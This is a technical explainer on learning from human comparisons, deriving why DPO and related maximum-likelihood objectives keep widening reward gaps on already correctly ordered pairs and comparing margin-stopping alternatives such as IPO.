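# Learning from human comparisons: why training keeps widening gaps between pairs already in the right order, and objectives that stop at a margin

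## How does a model learn from comparisons, and when is a pair in the right order?

Learning from comparisons is a stage in training a language model where the data are judgements that one answer is better than another. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Its first and longest training, on a very large body of text, makes it good at plausible continuations, but a plausible continuation of a question is often a poor answer. Developers can have experts write good answers for the model to imitate, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect.

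The standard objective for learning from comparisons raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. When a pair has a single recorded judgement, widening the gap always lowers the loss, even if the model already has the two answers in the right order. Other objectives stop at a set gap, and the evidence on whether stopping helps is mixed. Part of the difficulty is that "the right order" has two meanings, and a pair can be in the right order under one but not the other.

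The training data consists of comparison pairs, each with a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response somebody preferred. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, collected theirs through a chat window that showed two responses at each turn and asked the user to pick the more helpful and honest one. Such records don't include how much better the chosen response was, or how many other people would have chosen it.

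### From choices to scores

Turning these records into a training signal takes an assumption about where preferences come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single number, its score r, and sets the chance that a person prefers response a to response b at

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

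If a and b have equal scores, a has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance is 73% if a's score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Chess ratings work the same way on a different scale, where a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the chance as the probability that a person drawn at random from a population prefers a to b, so 80% means that four people in five would choose a.

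Giving each response a single score limits the preferences a model can represent. Suppose four people in five choose A over B, and four in five choose B over C. Odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, so two preferences at 4 to 1 mean that A must beat C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If only 80% choose A over C, the ordering is still consistent, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* and show that a larger network does not reduce the error it causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two further failures: preferences that run in a circle, and annotators with different tastes, which pairwise choices alone cannot reveal. Training keeps widening the gaps between scores even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

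A reward model is a separate network that learns the scores. Askell and colleagues built theirs from a language model with an added output that reads off one number at the end of the text, and trained it on each pair with the loss

log(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), where a is the preferred response.

This equals −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preference under the Bradley-Terry model. It is called the logistic loss.

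Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers, then collect comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near its starting point, a frozen copy known as the reference model. With π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the reference model's, the aim is to maximise

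the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), over responses y that the model itself writes.

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

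### Cutting out the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to reach the same goal without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the fact that the exact solution to the RLHF objective can be written as a formula.

To find it, divide the objective by −β and fold the reward into the logarithm. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising the average of log[π(y) / (π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β))]. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one, and Z does not depend on π. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between π and this distribution, which is zero only when the two are equal. The best model is therefore

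π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Nobody can compute Z, since it runs over every text the model could write. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z,

so any model is the best model for some reward, and one can read that reward off its probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z cancels. Write h for what is left apart from β:

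h = log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)).

The log-ratio gap h is the increase in the preferred response a's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same increase for the other response b. The reward gap is m = βh, and the DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(m). This is the same loss used to train a reward model, except that the rewards are computed from the language model's own probabilities instead of a separate network's scores. The term β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is called the implicit reward.

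In DPO, β multiplies the log-ratio gap to give the reward gap, rather than multiplying an explicit penalty. A reward gap of 0.7 requires a log-ratio gap of 7 when β is 0.1 and of 70 when β is 0.01. A larger β is meant to keep the model nearer the reference in this sense, that the same reward gap requires a smaller log-ratio gap. Some papers, including Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues', write τ for β.

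DPO and similar methods train on a fixed set of pairs, so in current practice they are one stage of training among several. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the open models that still use such a stage. He adds that a strong model now supplies most of the preferences that people once supplied. He regards DPO as a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model", since most laboratories have the engineers to run other methods that can produce better models.

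### Two ways for a pair to be in the right order

DPO normally starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so at the start h = 0, m = 0 and the predicted preference is 0.5 for every pair in the data. But the model already orders the two responses in each pair, because it gives one a higher probability than the other.

A made-up pair shows how the two can differ. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the other response −58, and β is 0.1. (A response's log-probability is the sum over all its words, so large negative numbers are normal.) The reference model is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the other response as the preferred one. Training changes the two log-probabilities as follows.

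| Stage | Preferred | Other | h | m | Predicted preference | Order by implicit reward | Model's own order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −58 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | tied | wrong |
| Early | −59 | −58.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.54 | right | wrong |
| Later | −57 | −62 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | right | right |

At the early stage, the preferred response has gained 1 and the other has lost 0.5, so the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The model would still produce the other response about 1.6 times as often. The order by implicit reward and the order by probability both match the recorded preference only at the later stage.

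If the reference model favours the wrong response by c in log-probability, the model's own order becomes correct once h exceeds c, which is 2 here. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the same condition as a threshold on the loss, −log σ(βc). For this pair, the loss starts at 0.693 and has to fall below 0.598. If the reference model had favoured the wrong response by 20, the loss would have to fall below 0.127, and the model's own order would stay wrong until it did.

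The opposite mismatch can also occur. Suppose the reference model has a pair in the right order, with log-probabilities of −58 for the preferred response and −60 for the other, and training on other pairs shifts these to −58.5 and −59.5. Then m is −0.1, so the implicit reward has the pair in the wrong order even though the model still gives the preferred response the higher probability. m also doesn't measure absolute levels. In the running example, log-probabilities of −65 and −70 give the same h of 7 as −57 and −62, even though both responses have become less likely in the first case. Wills and colleagues warn of this.

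Chen and colleagues favour ordering the responses in a pair by the model's own probabilities, because people sample from the model and not from its ratio to the reference. But raw probabilities depend on length. Each additional word lowers a response's probability, and preferred responses tend to be longer, so a model can get a pair "wrong" by this test just because the preferred response is longer. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of that effect. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, use the implicit reward and count a new pair as correct when m > 0. The "accuracy" reported in different papers may therefore measure different quantities.

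Both orders are only indirect tests of how well the model writes, because in practice the model will never produce a response with a log-probability of −57 word for word. Chen and colleagues say they do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

### Three meanings of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when its loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on fresh data. Over-optimisation is a separate problem in which the training objective keeps improving while output quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from RLHF to DPO. Writers on preference learning also use "overfitting" more loosely, for three problems that have different causes and need not occur together.

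Training can fit wrong labels. If somebody clicked on the worse response, training teaches the model to favour it. Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, at more than 25%. They distinguish plain mislabelling, which flips any pair with the same probability, from uncertainty, which mostly flips close calls. Wrong labels need not do much damage. Under simplified assumptions about the data, Im and Li prove that if the two kinds of example are well separated and there are enough of them, a model still orders nearly all new pairs correctly at noise rates not far below one half. Their proof covers only training that stops while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value, so it doesn't apply to a model that has gone on to fit every flipped pair.

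A correct label can also exaggerate how strong a preference is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer. If only a few people judge the pair, they may well all favour that response, making the preference in the data 100%. A single judgement always gives 100% for one response or the other, and Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of datasets either have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice.

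In the running example, a true preference of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of log 4 ≈ 1.39, or h ≈ 13.9. At h = 7 the model has both orders right but understates the preference at 0.67. At h = 30 it overstates the preference at 0.95. Modeling people's preferences accurately can therefore require widening the gap after the pair is in the right order, but a single recorded choice is not enough to determine where the widening should stop.

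The last problem is that training keeps updating on pairs the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues observed that DPO mostly widened the reward gap of pairs that the model's own probabilities already ranked correctly. The labels on these pairs may be right, and people's preferences may be as strong as the widened gap implies, so it is debatable whether this is "overfitting". But all pairs share one set of weights, so an update that widens the gap on a learned pair also changes what the model does on every other prompt. In the running example, if 999 of 1,000 people prefer the first response, the Bradley-Terry model gives h ≈ 69, but the language model already ranks the pair correctly at any h above 2.

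## Why does maximum likelihood keep widening the gap?

Reward models and DPO both use maximum likelihood, which means training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. No finite gap between two scores makes a recorded preference certain, so a wider gap always lowers the loss further. The size of that reduction depends on the slope of the loss.

### The push on a single pair

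Differentiating the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) with respect to the reward gap m gives

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −1 / (1 + e^m) = −σ(−m).

Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope, so each pair pushes its own m up with strength σ(−m), which we call the push. It equals 1 − σ(m), the probability the model still gives to the opposite choice. In DPO, every pair starts with a push of one half, and the push falls continuously as the gap grows, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives.

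| Reward gap m | Log-ratio gap h at β = 0.1 | Predicted preference | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

The row for m = 0.7 is the last stage of the running example, where the two log-probabilities are −57 and −62. By then the model is e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely to write the preferred response as the other one. The push is still 0.33, two thirds of its starting value, because the loss depends on m and not on the model's own odds.

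The model predicts the recorded preference with probability 0.99 when m = log 99 ≈ 4.6, or h ≈ 46. That multiplies the odds of the right response over the wrong one by about 10^20 compared with the reference model. The reference model favoured the wrong response by 7.4 to 1, so the trained model would favour the right one by about 10^19 to 1. The push would then be only 0.01, but still in the same direction.

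### Why the best gap is sometimes finite

The logistic loss doesn't always ask for an infinite gap. Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share p of them choose the first response. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m),

and its slope is σ(m) − p. The push is now p − σ(m), which reaches zero when the predicted preference equals the observed one, at m = log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.8 this is the gap of 1.39 from the running example. The push is 0.3 at the start and 0.13 at m = 0.7. By m = 2 it is −0.08, so training narrows a gap that has become too wide. The people who chose the other response supply the stopping point.

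With one recorded answer, p is 1 and nothing opposes the widening. Adding a few raters only partly solves this, because they may still all agree. When the true preference is 80%, three raters all agree 52% of the time, five raters 33% and ten raters 11%. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the empirical reward gap is infinite whenever the raters are unanimous, however many there are.

More data doesn't help either if it goes to the wrong pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second a thousand times and the first with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap, but the single comparison makes the fitted gap infinite whichever response wins. The third response wins with probability 0.27, and maximum likelihood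 then ranks it infinitely far above the best one. Zhu and colleagues also recall the standard result that the estimates converge to the true scores as comparisons accumulate. That result assumes that every pair keeps its share of the comparisons, whereas preference datasets mostly grow by adding new pairs with one label each.

The optimum is thus infinite only when the record is one-sided and the loss never becomes flat. The exact formula of the loss matters less. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that no strictly decreasing loss has a finite minimiser on data that a model can fit perfectly. The hinge loss does become flat, and gradient descent on it typically ends at a finite solution.

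### How fast the gap grows

An infinite optimum says little about the gap after a realistic amount of training. For a single pair one can work this out exactly. Suppose that a given push always moves the gap by the same amount, and choose the unit of time t so that the gap grows at a rate equal to the push:

dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m).

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

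m + e^m = t + 1.

The gap reaches 2 at t ≈ 8, 4 at t ≈ 58 and 8 at t ≈ 2,988. Once m is large, e^m is much larger than the other terms and m is close to log t, so each further unit of gap requires about 2.7 times as much training in total. The loss falls roughly as 1/t. Between t = 58 and t = 2,988, the gap doubles, which at β = 0.1 takes h from 40 to 80. Over the same period the loss drops from 0.018 to 0.0003, which would look flat on most plots.

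### Many pairs and one set of weights

In a real dataset the same weights determine every gap, so widening one might narrow another. The model can widen the gaps for two pairs with opposite labels only if it can tell the pairs apart. If it can't, the optimum may be finite even though each pair has only one label.

The simplest case is a linear model. Each pair is described by a vector x, the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and its gap is w·x, where w is a weight vector. The data are separable if some w makes every gap positive. Doubling such a w doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite w minimises the loss. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make this argument for preference data in *Less is More* and conclude that training needs regularisation or early stopping.

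Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. For the logistic loss and a small enough step size, gradient descent follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. The length of w therefore grows without limit, while its direction settles on that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator: among all weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

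This happens because the push fades as the gap grows. On a pair with a large gap m, the push is close to e^(−m), so after long training almost all of the total push comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps, known as support vectors. The updates add up to a combination of these pairs' feature vectors, and that combination is ŵ.

The gaps of the other pairs widen even faster. A support vector has ŵ·x = 1, so its gap grows like log t. A pair with ŵ·x = 3 has a gap that grows like 3 log t, even though its own contribution to the gradient falls roughly as 1/t³. This is because the updates driven by the support vectors also widen its gap, and by more than they widen the support vectors' own gaps.

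### What carries over to a language model

The theorem assumes a model that is linear in its weights, data that it can separate, and plain gradient descent.

Separability is probably the least troublesome of these. A linear model with more weights than pairs can usually fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, and language models have billions of weights but train on perhaps a hundred thousand pairs. Exact contradictions, such as the same pair labelled in both orders, would still keep some gaps finite.

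Linearity is harder to defend. Vardi's review, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), describes a weaker result for networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a power of the same factor. Once the loss is small enough, their weights also settle on a direction, but that direction is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions of the maximum-margin problem and may not be even a local optimum. The result generally does not cover networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input around the layer, and language models use these connections. Most language-model training also uses a different kind of optimiser, such as Adam, which separated the data in a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues without converging to the maximum-margin direction.

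I expect the growth to carry over better than the direction, because it requires only that the model can keep raising all the gaps together. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained for 4,000 epochs (passes over the data), the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 at epoch 50, when the training loss was already 0.1, to 27.5 at the end.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the theorem to DPO. They replace the language model with its linear approximation at the start of training, where each pair's feature vector is the gradient of its reward gap. DPO then becomes logistic regression, and the theorem applies if the pairs are separable. They also trained a real network, GPT-2 Medium, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. The average difference between the two responses' log-probabilities was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100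 and 128.6 after 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. This is far more repetition than a production model gets, and Sasaki and Sato warn that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. But the run shows that a language model trained with DPO can keep widening its gaps long after the pairs are in the right order.

### Ranked lists

Some datasets contain rankings of several responses to a prompt, which saves annotators from rereading the prompt for every pair. The usual model for such data, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is e^(score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over the responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

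Suppose somebody ranks three responses and the model gives them scores in that order, each a distance d above the next. The probability of the recorded ranking is

1/(1 + e^(−d) + e^(−2d)) × 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Under the Plackett-Luce model, if three responses have adjacent scores d apart, the probability of the recorded ranking is 1/6 at d = 0, 0.76 at d = 2 and 0.96 at d = 4, and it approaches 1 only as d goes to infinity. A longer list adds more choices to the product, but each becomes more probable as the scores spread out. As with pairs, a finite optimum requires disagreement in the data, such as a second annotator who reverses the order.

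Recording only the order can also throw away information that the developer already has. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, sampled eight responses per prompt and had a reward model estimate how often each would beat the others. The ranking loss depends only on the order of those estimates. In their example, it treats three responses rated 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three rated 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it spreads near-ties as far apart as clear wins. Their method returns to a sum over pairs and gives more weight to pairs whose ratings differ more. This slows the widening on near-ties but never stops it, because any pair with a positive weight is still pushed apart.

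### Does it matter within one epoch?

I think no training run comes near an infinite gap, because developers often pass over a preference dataset only once or a few times, and the push to widen a gap shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. For this reason, Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, build their theory around runs that stop after a limited number of steps. I find these facts less convincing as a reason to think that pairs already in the right order stop mattering.

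The push shrinks as m grows, but at the usual values of β even a large change in the model produces only a modest m. The push falls below 0.1 only when m exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.2. That takes an h of 22 at β = 0.1, 44 at the β = 0.05 that Liu and colleagues use, and 220 at β = 0.01. At h = 22, the odds between the two responses have already changed by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The push on h itself is βσ(−βh), so a smaller β makes it weaker at first but slower to fade. Once h exceeds about 31, the push on h is stronger at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1.

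Sasaki and Sato measured how evenly the push is spread by training two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with DPO on 1,000 pairs and adding up the push on each pair over the run. After one epoch, the 10% of pairs with the most push had received 11% to 12% of the total, barely more than an even share. Some of this evenness is inevitable, because every pair's push starts at 0.5, but the fading had done little in one epoch to single out the pairs that still needed work. After three epochs, the top tenth's share was 52% for Llama and 44% for Mistral, so the fading did set in, but only with repeated passes over the data.

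A pair's gap can also widen when its own push is negligible. Im and Li derive an equation for this in a simplified setting, where responses are one word long and only the model's output layer changes. The rate at which pair j's gap grows is proportional to the average, over all training pairs i, of

σ(−mᵢ) × (similarity of the response differences) × (similarity of the prompts),

where similarity is the inner product of the vectors that represent the two items. Suppose pair j has reached m = 4, so that its own push is 0.018, and another pair is still at m = 0 with a push of 0.5. If the combined similarity between them is a tenth of pair j's similarity to itself, the other pair contributes 0.05, nearly three times as much as pair j does. With a negative similarity it would narrow the gap instead. The same equation describes pairs that aren't in the training data at all. It also implies that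 a loss with a stopping point would remove a pair's own push without freezing its gap.

The optimiser can further reduce the effect of the shrinking gradient. For linear models with the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues show that taking larger steps as the gradient shrinks brings the weights to the maximum-margin direction much faster, with an error after t steps that falls as log t/√t instead of 1/log t. Adam has a related effect because it divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. When the gradients from all pairs shrink together, its updates shrink less than the gradients do.

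There is some direct evidence that one or two epochs of training can be enough to harm a reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF comparisons that a larger reward model had relabelled. With the ordinary logistic loss, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs. These were separate reward models, so the result doesn't settle what happens in DPO.

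Stopping early keeps the gaps finite but doesn't make them accurate. In the single-pair calculation, a run that ends at t = 8.4 leaves a gap of 2 whether 60% or 99.9% of people would have agreed with the recorded choice. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a single gradient step from equal scores, after which each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their three-response example, the second and third responses are equally good, but the second would be expected to lose to the first by 731 to 269, while the third has taken part in only one comparison. The second therefore ends up far below the third. The learning rate, β and the number of comparisons determine these gaps, and the strength of people's preferences has little effect. The KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived can't replace early stopping, because it doesn't make the optimum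 finite when each pair has one recorded preference.

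## Why does the penalty for leaving the reference model not prevent this?

The objective behind DPO includes a KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that when a preference is certain, even a large β does not keep the gap small, because the best model under the objective gives the losing response zero probability for any value of β.

### One objective for RLHF and DPO

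Their argument uses an objective built from preference probabilities instead of rewards. Write p(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a person prefers y to y′, and let Ψ be any function that never decreases as p rises. The aim is to maximise

the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − β KL(π, π₀),

where y comes from the model in training and y′ from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the data. Ψ determines how much a given rise in the preference probability is worth.

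Averaging Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ gives each response a fixed value g(y), which takes the place of the reward. The derivation that gave the best model for RLHF then gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(g(y)/β).

Now let Ψ be the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The result is the optimum that RLHF and DPO share.

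The link to the log-odds requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold. RLHF and DPO share an optimum even when it doesn't, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove this only for cases where the reward model's loss has a finite minimiser. If a pair has only one recorded preference, the loss on that pair alone has no finite minimiser.

### Where β drops out

Take two responses, a and b, which the reference model and μ both make equally likely, and let p be the probability that a person prefers a. Half of a's comparisons are with itself, where the log-odds are zero, and half are with b. So g(a) is half the log-odds of p, g(b) is minus that, and the optimum satisfies

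π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

At β = 1 the model's odds equal the odds among people, and at β = 10 they are the tenth root of those odds. For any p below 1, a larger β brings the model closer to an even split. At p = 1 the odds among people are infinite, so the model's odds are infinite for every β.

If Ψ(p) = p, then g(a) − g(b) = p − ½ and π(a) = σ((p − ½)/β). At p = 1, π(a) = σ(½/β), which still depends on β.

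| Share preferring a | Log-odds, β = 10 | Log-odds, β = 1 | Identity, β = 10 | Identity, β = 1 | Identity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.953 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.9999 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.993 |

(The entries are the optimal probability of a.)

The penalty does not prevent this because it is finite, while the reward is unbounded. Moving all the probability to a adds a penalty of only β log 2 here. In a language model, the penalty for removing one losing response is far smaller. The losing response in the running example has a log-probability of −58 under the reference model, and setting its probability to zero while rescaling the rest adds less than 10^−25 to the KL divergence.

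The log-odds also reward near-certainty heavily. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds another 4.6, although the first step means 49 more people in 100 prefer the response and the second means only about one more.

A pair with a single recorded choice always has p = 1, so m has no finite optimum, and neither does h, which is m divided by β. The value of β still affects how far h has moved by the time training stops.

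Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore proposed using the identity function as Ψ. Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), trains h towards a fixed target. Its objective is the probability that the model's response beats one drawn from μ, minus the KL penalty. Since g(y) now lies between 0 and 1, the optimum can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Any bounded Ψ also limits this factor. IPO does not need the Bradley-Terry model to hold.

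### The experiments behind the argument

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible responses. The model consisted of three adjustable numbers, converted into three probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps with Adam and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

The main dataset contains each pair once: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. If each option's comparison with itself counts as half a win, a wins 5/6 of its comparisons, b 1/2 and c 1/6. For a uniform reference, the formula above then gives IPO's optimal probabilities as 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and a's probability reaches 0.96 at β = 0.1.

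Three comparisons can also form a cycle, in which c beats a. Each response then has one win and one loss, and DPO's optimum is the reference model. The failure therefore depends on the comparisons being one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the most common case in real data is a response that never wins, which DPO pushes towards zero probability. If every response appears in only one pair, this happens to every dispreferred response in the dataset.

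In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the ordered example with six losses. Training with losses that keep falling as the gap grows, including DPO's, kept raising the probability of a. Training with losses that flatten or turn upwards did not drive it to 1. Tang and colleagues add that real preferences are almost never certain, so they expect the first group to behave reasonably well in practice. This is less reassuring when each pair has only one label, because disagreement can then show up only in other, similar pairs.

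Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test a language model, leaving that to future work. With nine samples per step, their runs used each of the three pairs about 54,000 times, far more than in normal language-model training. The results confirm where the optimum lies, but not how close a normal training run comes to it.

Their last experiment had four responses. A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 75%, C beats A 75%, and D beats each of the others 75%. No set of scores reproduces these percentages. Wills and colleagues prove that such scores exist exactly when the log-odds around every triangle of responses add up to zero. Around A, B and C, they add up to 6.8.

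Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO chose D as the best response, while DPO chose A because of its lopsided win over B. The DPO result does not follow from their published table. If all pairs count equally, DPO's optimum matches each response's predicted wins to its observed wins, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. D's probabilities of beating the other three responses add up to 2.25, and A's add up to 1.49. Fitting the table puts D's score about 0.85 above A's, which makes D roughly 5,000 times as likely as A at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference. The experiment may have sampled the pairs unevenly, or the table may contain a misprint. As published, the experiment isn't good evidence that the two methods choose different winners.

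### Does an underfitted reward model protect RLHF?

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, yet Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues considered it more robust in practice. They attributed this to reward models that underfit, though they gave no measurements to support the explanation. When one response wins every recorded comparison, the ideal reward gap is infinite, but developers regularise reward models, so the fitted gap stays finite. In the reinforcement learning stage, a finite reward is then balanced against the KL penalty, and β has its intended effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

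A finite reward gap does restore the effect of β. If a reward model ends with a gap of 3, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds on that pair by e^(3/β), which is 20 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 10. But a DPO run that ends at m = 3 changes the odds by the same factor. Underfitting can explain a difference between the methods only if reward models stop at smaller gaps than DPO does, but both use the same loss. Zhu and colleagues' reward models began to overfit after one to two epochs, so developers cannot count on underfitting.

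The two methods also apply their penalties to different responses. RLHF estimates the KL divergence using responses that the model writes during training, while DPO and IPO use only the responses in the dataset. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that if the dataset covers the possible responses poorly, a model trained with DPO or IPO can end up with an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even when all true rewards are bounded, so that no preference is certain. RLHF limits the divergence in the same setting. They attribute RLHF's advantage partly to this and partly to its separate reward model.

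Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the model's own responses. This did better than plain DPO on summarisation and on general chat benchmarks. They didn't add a reward model, so an underfitted one can't explain the gain.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points to earlier experiments in which both RLHF and DPO over-optimised. Underfitting may well reduce the damage in RLHF, but the evidence doesn't support calling it the main reason for the difference between the two methods.

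### What DPO penalises instead

DPO does hold the model near the reference to some extent, through the curvature of its loss. Tang and colleagues write DPO, IPO and related methods as one family with loss f(βh), where the choice of f distinguishes the methods. Near the start of training h is small, and a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

For DPO this approximation is log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8. The middle term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term pulls h back towards zero, its value at the reference model. If the approximation held everywhere, training would stop at βh = 2. But the terms it leaves out matter by then, and the actual loss still pushes the gap wider, with a strength of 0.12. The IPO loss is itself quadratic, so the approximation is exact and training does have a stopping point.

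The KL divergence has a similar gradient. Differentiating it gives the average, over responses y that the model currently writes, of the gradient of

½[log(π(y)/π₀(y))]².

So the KL penalty also acts like a squared penalty, but on the model's own responses. If training shifts probability to a response outside the dataset, the KL penalty applies to that response as soon as the model starts to write it, while the squared term in DPO never includes it.

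*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO constrain only h, even on the dataset's own responses, so the probability of each response can still move freely.

An example in the appendix to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper shows how much freedom this leaves. The reference model gives three responses a probability of one third each, but the data compare only a and b. Suppose that a always wins and β = 1. IPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever a is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as b. Two models that satisfy this are:

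| | a | b | c | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.02 |
| Second model | 0.0062 | 0.0038 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The second model almost always writes a response that nobody has judged, yet IPO's loss is the same for both models. IPO's optimum is unique only if the data cover every response that the reference model can write, which is impossible for all but very short text. A target for h therefore stops the gaps between training pairs from widening, but it doesn't ensure that the model as a whole stays near the reference.

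How often this freedom causes trouble depends on how the network generalises. Training starts at the reference model, where both penalties are zero. Tang and colleagues found in a summarisation model that the two penalties moved together near the reference model but stopped doing so when β was small.

### When the rewards are finite

The KL penalty can be too weak even when no preference is certain. Huang and colleagues assume that every true reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, which rules out infinite gaps. The optimum under the KL penalty can still multiply a response's probability under the reference model by up to about e^(R/β), or 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reward estimate for a rare response is too high, a factor this large can make that response dominate.

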